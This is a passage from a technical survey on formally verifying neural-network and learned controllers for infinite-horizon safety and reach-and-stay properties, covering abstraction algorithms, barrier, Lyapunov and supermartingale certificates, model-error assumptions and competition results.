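If x is in the safe set, the next state has a magnitude of at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it is in the safe set too. The same argument applies at every step, so a run that starts in the safe set stays there forever. The safe set is therefore an *inductive invariant set*, meaning a set that lies inside the safe set, contains the starting states, and has no single step leading out of it.

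The same calculation proves both the first-entry and eventual forms of reach-and-stay. After one step the magnitude is at most 0.9, and after two it is at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.85, so every run enters the goal set by step 2. From any state in the goal set, the next magnitude is at most 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.4 = 0.825, so the run never leaves.

These results hold for every sequence of disturbances, however unlikely. If the goal set were slightly smaller, from −0.75 to 0.75, a series of disturbances close to 0.4 would push the state towards 0.8 and out of the set. With independent disturbances and all values equally likely, the state would be outside this smaller set on only about one step in 900,000, once the effect of the starting state had faded. Nearly all 1,000-step episodes would pass, but an infinite run would leave the set again and again, so the satisfaction probability would be 0.

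The safe set is often not inductive. In the earlier car example, the car was still clear of the wall when a collision was already unavoidable. The proof needs a smaller set, such as the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10 + 1 metres, where v is the speed. The term v²/10 is the stopping distance, so if the controller brakes fully whenever the car reaches the edge of this set, the car never leaves it. Finding such a set is harder than checking it, which takes one line of algebra.

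### Fixed-point algorithms

A computer can search for the set if the model has finitely many states. To get such a model from a continuous system, one divides the state space into cells and lists, for each cell, all the cells that the system could enter one step later. The list may include cells that the system can't enter in one step, but it must not omit any that it can. Every run of the system then corresponds to a path through this *finite abstraction*, so any property that holds for all paths also holds for all runs.

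The following abstraction has seven safe cells, three of them in the goal set.

| Cell | Possible next cells | In the goal set |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | yes |
| B | A | yes |
| C | D | yes |
| D | A | no |
| E | C, D | no |
| F | E, G | no |
| G | F, outside the safe set | no |

For invariance, the algorithm starts with all the safe cells and removes every cell that might lead outside the current set. It repeats this until nothing changes. Here the first round removes G, which might lead to an unsafe state, and the second removes F, which might lead to G. The third round removes nothing, so A, B, C, D and E form an inductive invariant set. The algorithm must stop because every round except the last removes at least one cell.

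For reachability, the set grows instead. The algorithm starts with the goal cells and, in each round, adds every cell whose possible next cells are all in the current set. A run from a cell added in round k reaches the goal set within k steps.

Van der Velden combines the two algorithms to verify reach-and-stay. The invariance algorithm is first applied to the goal set, where it removes C and leaves A and B. The reachability algorithm then takes A and B as its target and adds D, C and E, in that order. Every run from these five cells eventually stays in A and B, which proves the eventual form.

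It does not prove the first-entry form, because a run from E might enter the goal set at C, leave for D, and only then reach A. The second stage can prove the first-entry form only if it never adds a goal cell that the first stage removed. With that restriction it adds only D, and the proof covers runs from A, B and D.

### How COSYNNC verifies a controller

COSYNNC rewards and penalises finite episodes in its training routine and uses these algorithms in its second routine. In the second, the controller acts greedily and gives every state in a cell the same input, so the abstraction needs only the transitions that this input can cause.

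To find the transitions from a cell in a system with linear dynamics, the routine moves the cell's corners forward by one sampling period. Every state in the cell ends up inside the convex shape that the moved corners span. The routine searches outwards from the centre of this shape for cells that overlap it, but counts a neighbouring cell only if one of that cell's corners lies inside the shape. This test can miss a transition, because the shape can overlap the side of a cell without containing any of its corners. The guarantees for linear systems below are therefore the thesis's claims, which hold only if no missed transition affects the result.

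For nonlinear dynamics, the routine moves only the centre of the cell and surrounds the result with a box large enough to contain the end point of every state in the cell. For example, suppose a unicycle travels at constant speed v while the controller steers, and each cell extends 0.05 from its centre in every coordinate, including the heading. A heading error of 0.05 adds at most 0.05v to the position error per second, so after a sampling period of 0.3 seconds the box must extend 0.05 + 0.015v from its centre in each position coordinate.

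The fixed-point algorithm then finds the *winning set*, the cells from which the specification provably holds. COSYNNC can use this set to guide further training, for example by starting episodes only from cells just outside it, where the network may need to learn just a few more steps. Van der Velden recommends rotating between several sets of starting states so that the network does not lose behaviour it has already learned. Some states outside the winning set may be impossible to control, and training on them wastes time.

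For reachability, COSYNNC can also count an episode as a pass as soon as it enters the latest winning set, the cells from which an earlier version of the network was proved to reach the target. Training has changed the network since then, so some of those cells may no longer be winning. Some episodes may therefore be wrongly counted as passes during training, but the final guarantee still holds because it comes from a new analysis of the current network.

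Van der Velden compared COSYNNC with SCOTS, a program that computes a controller directly from the abstraction, without a neural network. The sizes of the winning sets are percentages of all cells.

| System | Specification | Cells | Winning set: COSYNNC | Winning set: SCOTS | Time: COSYNNC | Time: SCOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket moving vertically | reachability | 20,301 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 2,842 s | 179 s |
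| Unstable system with two inputs | invariance | 10,201 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 2,328 s | 99 s |
| DC-to-DC converter | reachability | 40,401 | 92.8% | 93.6% | 1,394 s | 380 s |
| Unicycle | reachability | 642,663 | 79.5% | 93.7% | 5,612 s | 136 s |

The second row is the earlier invariance example, in which an episode could pass just before the state left the safe set. Its 25.5 per cent is the entire safe set. Training used only these short episodes, but according to the thesis the controller keeps the system safe forever from every starting state in that set. The only evidence that the system stays safe forever comes from the one-step transitions.

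The reachability results also show the difference between a passed episode and a proof. For the rocket, the converter and the unicycle, van der Velden marks cells that are not in the winning set even though their centre reaches the goal set in a simulation. The simulation shows only that the centre reaches the goal set, and other states in the same cell might not.

SCOTS was faster on every system and never had a smaller winning set. The network's advantage is that it is smaller. For example, the rocket controller takes 781 bytes, against 13,791 for the one from SCOTS. However, a user who does not know in advance where the system will start also needs to store the winning set. Van der Velden trained further networks to do this, but the one for the unicycle wrongly classified 1.89 per cent of all states as winning, so it would report a guarantee for states that have none.

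### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

With 100 cells per variable, a system with three variables has a million cells and one with four has 100 million. A *certificate* avoids such lists by describing the set with a function of the state. Some simple conditions on the function then imply a property of every infinite run.

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, collect certificates for systems that move in continuous time without random disturbances. For invariance they use a *barrier certificate*, a function B with three conditions:

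- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, the motion of the system makes it decrease.

For a run to become unsafe, B would have to go from zero or below to a positive value. B would have to cross zero on the way, which the third condition rules out. In discrete time, B can jump over zero in one step, so the third condition instead requires that no step lead from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. For x′ = 0.5x + w, the function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets this condition.

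A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles down. It is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run away from the equilibrium, like energy that the system keeps losing. With a persistent disturbance, V can keep falling only until the state is near the equilibrium, which is enough for reach-and-stay if the goal set is large enough. In the same example, V(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.5|x| − 0.4 at each step, which is more than 0.025 whenever the state is outside the goal set. A run that starts at 1 or below must therefore enter the goal set within six steps. The direct calculation gave two, but this bound uses only a condition on single steps.

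For reach-and-stay, Edwards and colleagues combine both ideas in one function, V. V starts at zero or below and is positive on the boundary of the safe region. It must fall at some minimum rate until the state enters a region inside the goal set where V is below a chosen level. The state then stays in that region because V would have to rise for it to leave, so finding such a V proves the eventual form.

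Finding such a function by hand is difficult, so their program uses two components in a loop. A *learner* trains a neural network to meet the conditions on a sample of states, and can train the controller at the same time. A *verifier* then uses a solver to search the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample and some nearby states to its sample and trains again. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the certificate is valid for every state in the region, not only those in the sample.

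### A certificate for a docking spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used such a loop for a learned controller that docks a 12-kilogram spacecraft with another. The controller can apply a force of up to 1 newton in each of two directions. The spacecraft's speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 plus about 0.002 times its distance from the target in metres.

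The team first trained controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each from 4,000 random starts. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked every time and never exceeded the speed limit. One with two layers of 32 neurons also docked every time, but stayed within the limit in only 5 per cent of runs.

The certificate is a second neural network, V, which must meet three conditions:

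- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1.00001 in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the goal set where V is at most 1, one step lowers V by at least 0.0000001.

V therefore stays at or below 1 until the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft cannot enter an unsafe state before then. V is also bounded below, so it cannot keep falling forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal set. This argument gives no useful deadline, because the conditions allow V to take 10 million steps to fall from 1 to 0. In simulation, the controller with two layers of 64 neurons docked the spacecraft in 55 steps on average.

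To keep verification manageable, the team used only 20 neurons in each of the controller's two layers and 30 in each of the certificate's. They made five attempts of up to 12 hours each for every starting region. The standard method succeeded only once, for starts within 1 metre of the target in each direction. The team then fixed the values of V in the goal and unsafe sets by hand, so that the network had to learn only the values in between. This worked for starts up to 3 metres away.

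For larger regions, they used a chain of controllers. Each controller only has to bring the spacecraft into the region where the next one already has a certificate. A chain of five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction and took a little over nine hours to train and verify.

A verified certificate proves that every run of the model from the starting region docks safely, but it does not prove reach-and-stay, because its conditions do not restrict steps that begin inside the goal set. Edwards and colleagues show how to prove the "stay" part with a second function, a barrier certificate that treats the goal set as the starting region and the edge of a larger final set as unsafe. The state may then leave the goal set but not the final set.

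### Induction over several steps

A safe system can fail the one-step check. Suppose a safe state d has an unsafe successor, but the system can enter d only from unsafe states. The check fails at d because it covers every safe state, even though a run that starts in any other safe state never reaches d. *k-induction* instead requires that the first k states of every run be safe, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. With k = 2, the check no longer fails at d, because no safe state leads to d.

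Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* to study progress towards docking. The distance to the target does not fall at every step, since the spacecraft may first have to turn round. The team therefore looked for a number k such that, after k steps, either the distance or the speed is lower by at least a small fixed amount. The speed cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer to the target.

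Their first controller, with 256 neurons in each layer, failed this check in many regions for every k they tried. In one counterexample, it moved the spacecraft steadily away from the target for many steps before turning back. They changed the reward to favour direct routes and reduced each layer to 20 neurons. They then divided the starting region, which extended 25 metres from the target in each direction, into 71 parts and verified the property in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12. The median part took less than 2 seconds to verify and the slowest took about 72 minutes.

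The property shows that the spacecraft eventually moves towards the target, but not that it docks, because it might later move away. To prove docking, the team would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the target always gets closer by some minimum amount within a bounded number of steps. They left this for future work.

They also tried a grid of cells, as in COSYNNC. The resulting graph contained cycles, and dividing the cells further only revealed longer ones. Some of these cycles may have come from over-approximated transitions that no real run could follow forever. But an algorithm that uses only the graph cannot rule them out, so this approach proved nothing about docking.

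### Reachable sets that close a loop

The methods for K-step safety compute a box for each step that contains all possible states at that step. These boxes can also prove a property of infinite runs if one step's box lies inside the previous step's box. Every state in the earlier box then leads to a state in the same box, which makes the earlier box an invariant set.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains controllers to make this happen. After a chosen step, the training penalises changes in the box from one step to the next. In a test with a simulated unicycle, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. This proved, with no need to simulate further steps, that the unicycle never leaves the box for step 22 once it is inside.

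However, the box was about 5.5 long and 1 wide, while the goal set was a square with sides of length 1. The proof therefore establishes that the unicycle stays near the goal, but not reach-and-stay for the goal set.

In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, Wang and Zhu apply the same principle to longer loops. In one task, a car in a valley has to drive back and forth between two hilltops forever. Their method trains one controller for each direction and verifies that each reaches its hilltop within a fixed number of steps, at a position and speed within the range that the other controller can start from. Induction over the trips then proves that the car can continue forever.

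Three of the eight tasks require reach-and-stay in its eventual form. One controller brings the system to the goal set. A second controller keeps it there by repeatedly returning it to the states from which the second controller started, without letting it leave the goal set in between. Disturbances may be random but must have a known bound.

Wang and Zhu first train a neural network for each part of a task, then approximate it with a simpler controller whose output is a linear function of the state, with different coefficients at each step. They adjust this controller until it passes verification, so the proof applies to the controller and not to the original network. In a task that requires endless laps through four rooms, the network collided with a wall, while the simpler controller provably completes every lap.

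### Certificates for random systems

The proofs so far cover every run, so they need a known bound on the disturbances. If the noise is unbounded, some runs may fail under any controller, and a proof can only give a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification.

Such a proof can use a function V that is never negative and whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The values of V along a run then form a *supermartingale*. If V starts at α, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level β is at most α/β. To see why, suppose we stop each run when V reaches β. If this happens with probability p, the average final value of V is at least pβ. But the average cannot rise above α, so p is at most α/β.

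In an earlier example, the noise fades as the state approaches 0, so that the expected square of the state halves at each step. With V = x², a run that starts at 0.1 has V = 0.01, and it must reach V = 1 to leave the interval from −1 to 1. The probability that it ever does so is at most 0.01, so the run stays in the interval forever with probability at least 0.99, the bound quoted in that example. This bound is proved for infinite runs without any simulation.

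*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends this approach to continuous-time systems, for which a certificate for separate time steps gives no formal guarantee. It replaces the condition on V's next value with one on V's average rate of change, which includes the effect of the noise.

Noise can stabilise a system. They describe one whose state grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 without noise, but shrinks towards zero in almost every run if the noise is proportional to the state and strong enough. Suppose the noise has strength 1, the state x starts at 1, and values of 10 or more are unsafe. Without noise, x would reach 10 after about 5.8 units of time. With noise, the average of V = x^0.2 stays constant, so the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most 1/10^0.2 ≈ 0.63. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least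 0.37.

To prove that a system reaches a goal set, avoids an unsafe set and then stays in the goal set, their rule uses four levels, α₂ < β₂ < α₁ < β₁. V must never be negative and must meet these conditions:

- V is at most α₁ in every starting state.
- V is at least β₁ in every unsafe state.
- Every state where V is at most β₂ is in the goal set.
- Between the levels α₂ and β₁, V falls on average at some minimum rate.

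V falls on average, so in any run it must eventually either drop to α₂, deep inside the goal set, or rise to β₁. The probability that it rises to β₁ is at most α₁/β₁, so the run reaches the goal set safely with probability at least 1 − α₁/β₁. Once V is at α₂, the same argument gives a probability of at least 1 − α₂/β₂ that V never reaches β₂ and the run stays in the goal set forever. If α₂ = 0.09, β₂ = 0.9, α₁ = 1 and β₁ = 10, each bound is 0.9, and the probability that a run reaches the goal set safely and then stays there is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

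However, the bound for staying also requires that V not rise on average below α₂ either, a condition the published rule omits. Otherwise, V may return to α₂ repeatedly. Each return is another chance to escape past β₂, and over an infinite run escape can become certain.

This affects one of the two systems on which Neustroev and colleagues tested their method. For each system, they trained a neural network as the certificate, divided the state space into cells, and computed bounds on V and its average rate of change in every cell. Each round of verification took about 15 seconds on average for the first system and 21 seconds for the second.

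The first system is an inverted pendulum with a neural-network controller and noise of constant strength. Like the earlier system with persistent Gaussian noise, it eventually leaves any bounded goal set with probability 1, so a positive bound on the probability of staying there forever cannot be correct. The bound on the probability of reaching the goal set safely does not depend on the missing condition. The second system is a two-variable version of a random process common in finance. Its noise is proportional to the state and vanishes at the equilibrium, so a certificate can meet the extra condition and prove a positive probability of staying forever.

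## Whether the assumptions behind each guarantee can be checked

The guarantees for infinite runs depend on facts that episodes do not supply, such as a minimum transition probability, a Lipschitz constant or a correct model of the system. The proofs assume these facts, so an engineer still has to establish them for a real machine. Much of the disagreement between the views is about whether that is possible.

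### Constants estimated from the same data

The method of Daca and colleagues judges from simulations whether a run has entered a set of states that it cannot leave, and requires knowing only the minimum transition probability, p_min. As in the earlier example, assuming that p_min is 0.01 lets a user claim 99.9 per cent confidence after 688 visits to each state. But if the set has an exit with probability 0.001, the run misses it with probability 0.999⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.50, so the real confidence is only about 50 per cent.

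Asking for more confidence only partly compensates for overestimating p_min. When the assumed p_min is ten times too high, the real error probability is about the tenth root of the claimed one, so a claimed error of one in a million becomes about one in four. Fischer's confidence score for a single run has the same weakness. After 688 visits, correcting p_min from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the score from about 1,000 to about 2. Underestimating p_min is safe but requires more visits. Assuming 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the required number from 688 to about 6,900.

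The frequency of the rarest transition in the data is not a safe estimate of p_min, because the most dangerous transition may not have occurred yet. If 100,000 steps of the leaky chain contain no exit, the only transition in the data is from the safe state back to itself. The estimate of p_min is then 1, and the algorithm would classify the safe state as sealed after a single visit. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003 per cent on the probability of an unseen exit, with 95 per cent confidence, but the algorithm needs a lower bound.

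The recurrence time that Perez and colleagues use is no easier to estimate. It is one step for the sealed chain and, at ε = 0.05, about 3 million steps for a leaky chain with an exit probability of one in a million. If the data contained no exit, the estimate would be one step for both chains.

A user can estimate a Lipschitz constant from data by dividing the distance between two observed states after one step by their original distance. The largest such ratio is a lower bound on the constant, but the algorithm of Strong and colleagues needs an upper bound. Suppose a closed loop halves the state, except in an interval 0.001 wide where the next state rises to 1.2. If the user samples 1,000 states at random between −1 and 1, the probability that they all miss that interval is about 0.61. If they all miss it, the user would estimate the constant as 0.5 instead of about 2,000, and could "prove"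 that the system never leaves the range from −1 to 1, although it leaves in one step from some states.

A user can know these constants when someone built them into the system. If a communication protocol chooses one of eight waiting times with equal probability, the programmer knows that each has probability 1/8. One can also calculate an upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant from its weights. But a physical process has no source code that gives its constants, and a continuous one may not have a useful p_min. Dividing its states into cells gives finitely many transitions, but the probability of moving to a particular cell usually depends on where the state is within its current cell, so the cells do not form a Markov chain. Some transitions may also be extremely rare. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, even the safest controller left the safe set with probability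 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Ruling out an exit that rare, with an error probability of 0.001, takes about 12 million visits.

### Errors in the model

A proof from equations avoids estimating p_min, but it applies to the real system only if the equations describe that system accurately enough.

*Integration error* arises when a simulator replaces continuous motion with separate time steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition for programs that verify neural-network controllers. The discrete-time versions of the competition's tasks use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state keeps its current rate of change throughout each step. If a frictionless cart on a spring oscillates at one radian per second, the size of its swing stays constant, but forward Euler with steps of 0.1 seconds makes the swing grow by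 0.5 per cent per step, or to 2.7 times its original size after 20 seconds. The simulated cart could therefore violate an invariance specification that the real cart satisfies.

The opposite mistake, modelling a growing swing as a shrinking one, is more dangerous. Backward Euler integration, which uses the rate of change at the end of each step, makes the same swing shrink. If a motor feeds energy into the spring so that the swing grows by 0.1 per cent per step, it still shrinks by about 0.4 per cent per step in the backward Euler model. A valid proof could then show that the model is stable even though the cart is not.

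One failed episode refutes invariance for the simulator, but not necessarily for the equations it simulates. The developers of CORA, one of the four programs in the competition, therefore recheck every failed simulation with a method that encloses the exact solution in a set.

A small difference in timing can also reverse a verdict. In the competition's single-pendulum task, the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian throughout the second half of a one-second run. Three programs verified that it does. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum is still outside the range after half a second. Both verdicts can be correct, because the same network and pendulum form a different closed loop when the torque updates continuously.

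*Quantisation* is the rounding of measurements, inputs and stored numbers. In the earlier system x′ = 0.5x + w, every state between −0.85 and 0.85 moves to a state of magnitude at most 0.825. If sensor rounding can shift the next state by a further 0.03, the system may leave the goal set and the proof fails. More generally, suppose a certificate's value changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the real next state is within e of the predicted one. The one-step condition still holds if the model satisfies it with a margin greater than K × e.

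That margin can be very small. The certificate for the docking spacecraft had to fall by at least 0.0000001 per step, which is about the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers near 1. It may fall much faster in most states, but the verified condition doesn't guarantee that.

Unmodelled disturbances can leave a system with no invariant set. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, study a cart whose motor can accelerate it by up to 3 units in either direction, against a disturbance of up to 2. If the disturbance could reach 3.1 and persist, it could push the cart out of any bounded region, whatever the controller did. The team acknowledges that its trained controllers cannot guarantee success when the assumed dynamics or sets are inaccurate.

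A model that is accurate today may also become wrong through *drift*, for example as parts wear out. In the system x′ = 0.5x + w, the range from −1 to 1 remains invariant as long as the coefficient 0.5 does not rise above 0.6. If wear increases it by 0.001 a month, the guarantee lasts 100 months, although it was proved for all future time.

An engineer can compare every real step with the set of next states the model allows, and a single step outside that set refutes the model. But "every step stays within the model's predictions" is itself an invariance specification, so no finite number of matching steps can confirm it. Physical limits, such as a motor's maximum force, can support a stronger claim, and regular recalibration can limit drift. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) conclude that full certainty about future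 events is almost never achievable in unstructured real-world settings, and they recommend learning or refining models while the robot operates.

### Certificate conditions tested on samples

Even with a correct model, someone has to check the certificate's conditions in every state. According to Manganaris and colleagues, a learned certificate may fail to meet them because the chosen type of network cannot represent a valid certificate, or because training enforced the conditions only on the sampled states. Solvers can check the whole region, but they are slow for large networks, so people may be tempted to test many random states instead.

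Suppose a tester samples 30,000 states from those the system visits in operation, and the one-step condition holds in all of them. By the rule of three, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the condition fails in at most one visited state in 10,000. But at that rate, the condition would fail about once every 10,000 steps, or every 200 seconds at 50 steps a second. If failures were independent, the probability of 100,000 steps without one would be only about 0.00005.

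A sampled check gives only a likelihood that the condition holds, but the certificate's proof by induction requires it to hold at every step. If the condition fails, the state may leave the certified set without violating the specification, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

The result also depends on where the samples come from. If the tester spreads them evenly over the state space, they may easily miss a region where the condition fails if it fills only one ten-thousandth of the space. The system might never enter that region, or it might settle there and violate the condition at every step. The second case is quite plausible for a Lyapunov function, because every run is supposed to end near the equilibrium.

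Sampled one-step checks can still reveal failures that would occur only after an episode ends. The earlier controller drifts by 0.0009 per step and passes every 1,000-step episode from 0. If the tester instead samples 10,000 states uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and simulates one step from each, the probability that at least one leaves the safe set is 0.99. But to turn these checks into a proof, the tester needs a solver or a Lipschitz constant that covers the gaps between samples.

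### What current tools can verify

The 2026 competition had 12 tasks and four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), which all ran on the same hardware. Every task covers a period of at most 40 seconds, so none of the results proves invariance or reach-and-stay for an infinite run. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Task | State variables | Period | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
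| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | all four verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 s and JuliaReach in 825 s; CORA reached no verdict |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | three programs refuted it, in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor that must reach an altitude and hold it | 12 | 5 s | CORA verified it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach reached no verdict |
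| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA verified it in 227 s for a smaller starting region; CROWN-Reach reached no verdict |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach reached no verdict |

Some tasks include several controllers or starting conditions, counted here as separate cases. CORA verified 14 cases, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. CROWN-Reach verified 14, refuted 7 and left 1 undecided. JuliaReach verified 11, refuted 4 and left 2 undecided. The results table for immrax has six cases, four verified and two refuted, but the accompanying text describes one of the refuted cases, on attitude control, as verified. Sasaki and colleagues list no timeouts, and a case without a verdict appears as "unknown".

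The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a system is to verify. Two programs verified the quadrotor, which has twelve, but the docking spacecraft, which has four, has remained unsolved for another year. Simulations of the spacecraft look stable, yet the set of possible states that CORA computes grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target.

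For the cart and pole, they suspect that the frequent control steps cause the difficulty. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 steps, the length of a full episode in the current version of Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*. Each step can add excess to the computed set. The requirement is also strict, since the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero for the last two seconds. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting region to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of its volume.

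The starting region matters even more for the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach had to divide the region into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a region one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The programs settled essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025, although some ran faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one task from 232 to 66 seconds.

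Training a controller on sets of states instead of single states can make it much faster to verify. For a robot that must drive round an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained with standard reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states.

A one-step certificate doesn't accumulate excess over hundreds of steps, but its conditions must hold throughout a region. Mandal and colleagues obtained verified certificates for the same type of spacecraft using a controller with 20 neurons in each of its two layers, while the competition's docking controller has 256. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. The most capable robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, and work on verifying these has only begun.

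### Reach-avoid-stay by deep reinforcement learning

Some researchers use larger networks and forgo verifying the finished controller. In a *reach-avoid-stay* task, the system must reach a target, avoid obstacles and then remain in the target under any disturbance within known bounds. For such tasks, Chenevert and colleagues first learn which part of the target the system can stay in forever, along with a controller that keeps it there. They then train a second controller to reach that part safely.

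Without training errors, this method provably finds every state from which the task is possible. It was also tested with neural networks on two simulated systems: an air taxi that must avoid a building and two other aircraft, and a tractor that must pull up beside a moving harvester and match its speed.

The learned sets were tested on 2,000 simulated trajectories of 500 steps, half starting inside each set and half outside, with disturbances from a network trained to make the controller fail. The controllers were then compared with ones trained only to reach the target safely, using 1,000 starting points inside the learned set.

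| Measure | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 18 | 5 |
| Learned set correctly predicts success or failure | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| Reach-avoid-stay controller completes the task | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Reach-avoid controller reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid controller also stays | 0% | 73.5% |

The last two rows show that reaching the target is poor evidence of being able to stay there. The reach-avoid controller for the taxi nearly always arrived, but always too fast to stop inside the target. The two-step method mostly fixes this, because the second controller aims for states where the taxi is slow enough to stay.

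Without training errors, the success rate from inside the learned set would be 100 per cent. The taxi's 70 failures and the tractor's 7 therefore show that the guarantee does not hold for the trained networks. The successes cover only finite trajectories. As in van der Velden's thesis, the definition uses the eventual form of reach-and-stay, while the test uses the first-entry form. The test disturbances also come from a trained adversary, which may not find the worst ones.

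Longer tests alone do not remove one difficulty in learning where the system can stay forever. The first network approximates a function H that is exactly 0 at states from which the system can stay and negative elsewhere. H discounts a future departure by γ for each step until it happens. If γ is 0.99 and the system leaves after 1,000 steps, straying at most one unit from the target, H is between −0.00005 and 0. The team reports that well-trained networks typically have a training loss between 0.001 and 0.01. An approximation that coarse may not distinguish a late departure from none at all.

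### Discounted reachability on a grid

In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2026) object that two earlier reinforcement-learning methods for reach-avoid-stay offer no way to verify the sets they learn, so in practice the methods guarantee neither safety nor staying. The same objection can be made to the results for the taxi and the tractor.

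Their alternative computes the set from the system's equations, for continuous motion and the worst disturbance within known bounds. It first constructs a Lyapunov-like function that shows where a controller can drive the system towards a small invariant set and keep it there. The largest level set of this function that fits inside the target becomes the new target. A second function, V, is negative at exactly the states from which some controller can drive the system to the new target without violating a constraint.

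V discounts later times at a rate γ, where a larger γ means stronger discounting, unlike in reinforcement learning. Discounting makes the calculation converge to a unique solution from any initial guess, and each update over a time T multiplies the error by e^(−γT). Because the discount factor is positive, it does not change which states have a negative value. In theory, then, the answer is exact for every positive γ, and no episode has to end at the right moment.

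The computed answer is approximate because the program solves for V on a grid. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a point that moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. It must reach the range from −1 to 1 without going beyond −2 or 2, which is possible from every state between −2 and 2. With γ = 100, the calculation appeared to converge after 6 time steps, although the point needs about 50 steps to reach the target from the edge. The program also gave some states near the edge a tiny positive value, which wrongly excluded them. They write that in such cases "we cannot tell if the value function truly converges" without further information. They suggest keeping γ between one and three times the Lipschitz constant of the equations, and leave the accuracy of the numerical solution to future work.

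The main example is a car with three state variables, on a grid of 71 × 71 × 31, or about 156,000 points. For γ between 1.5 and 3, the computed sets were nearly identical. At γ = 5 and above, sharp oscillations appeared near the obstacles and made the boundary of the set inaccurate. The air taxi has 18 state variables, so even a coarse grid with 10 points per variable would have 10¹⁸ points.
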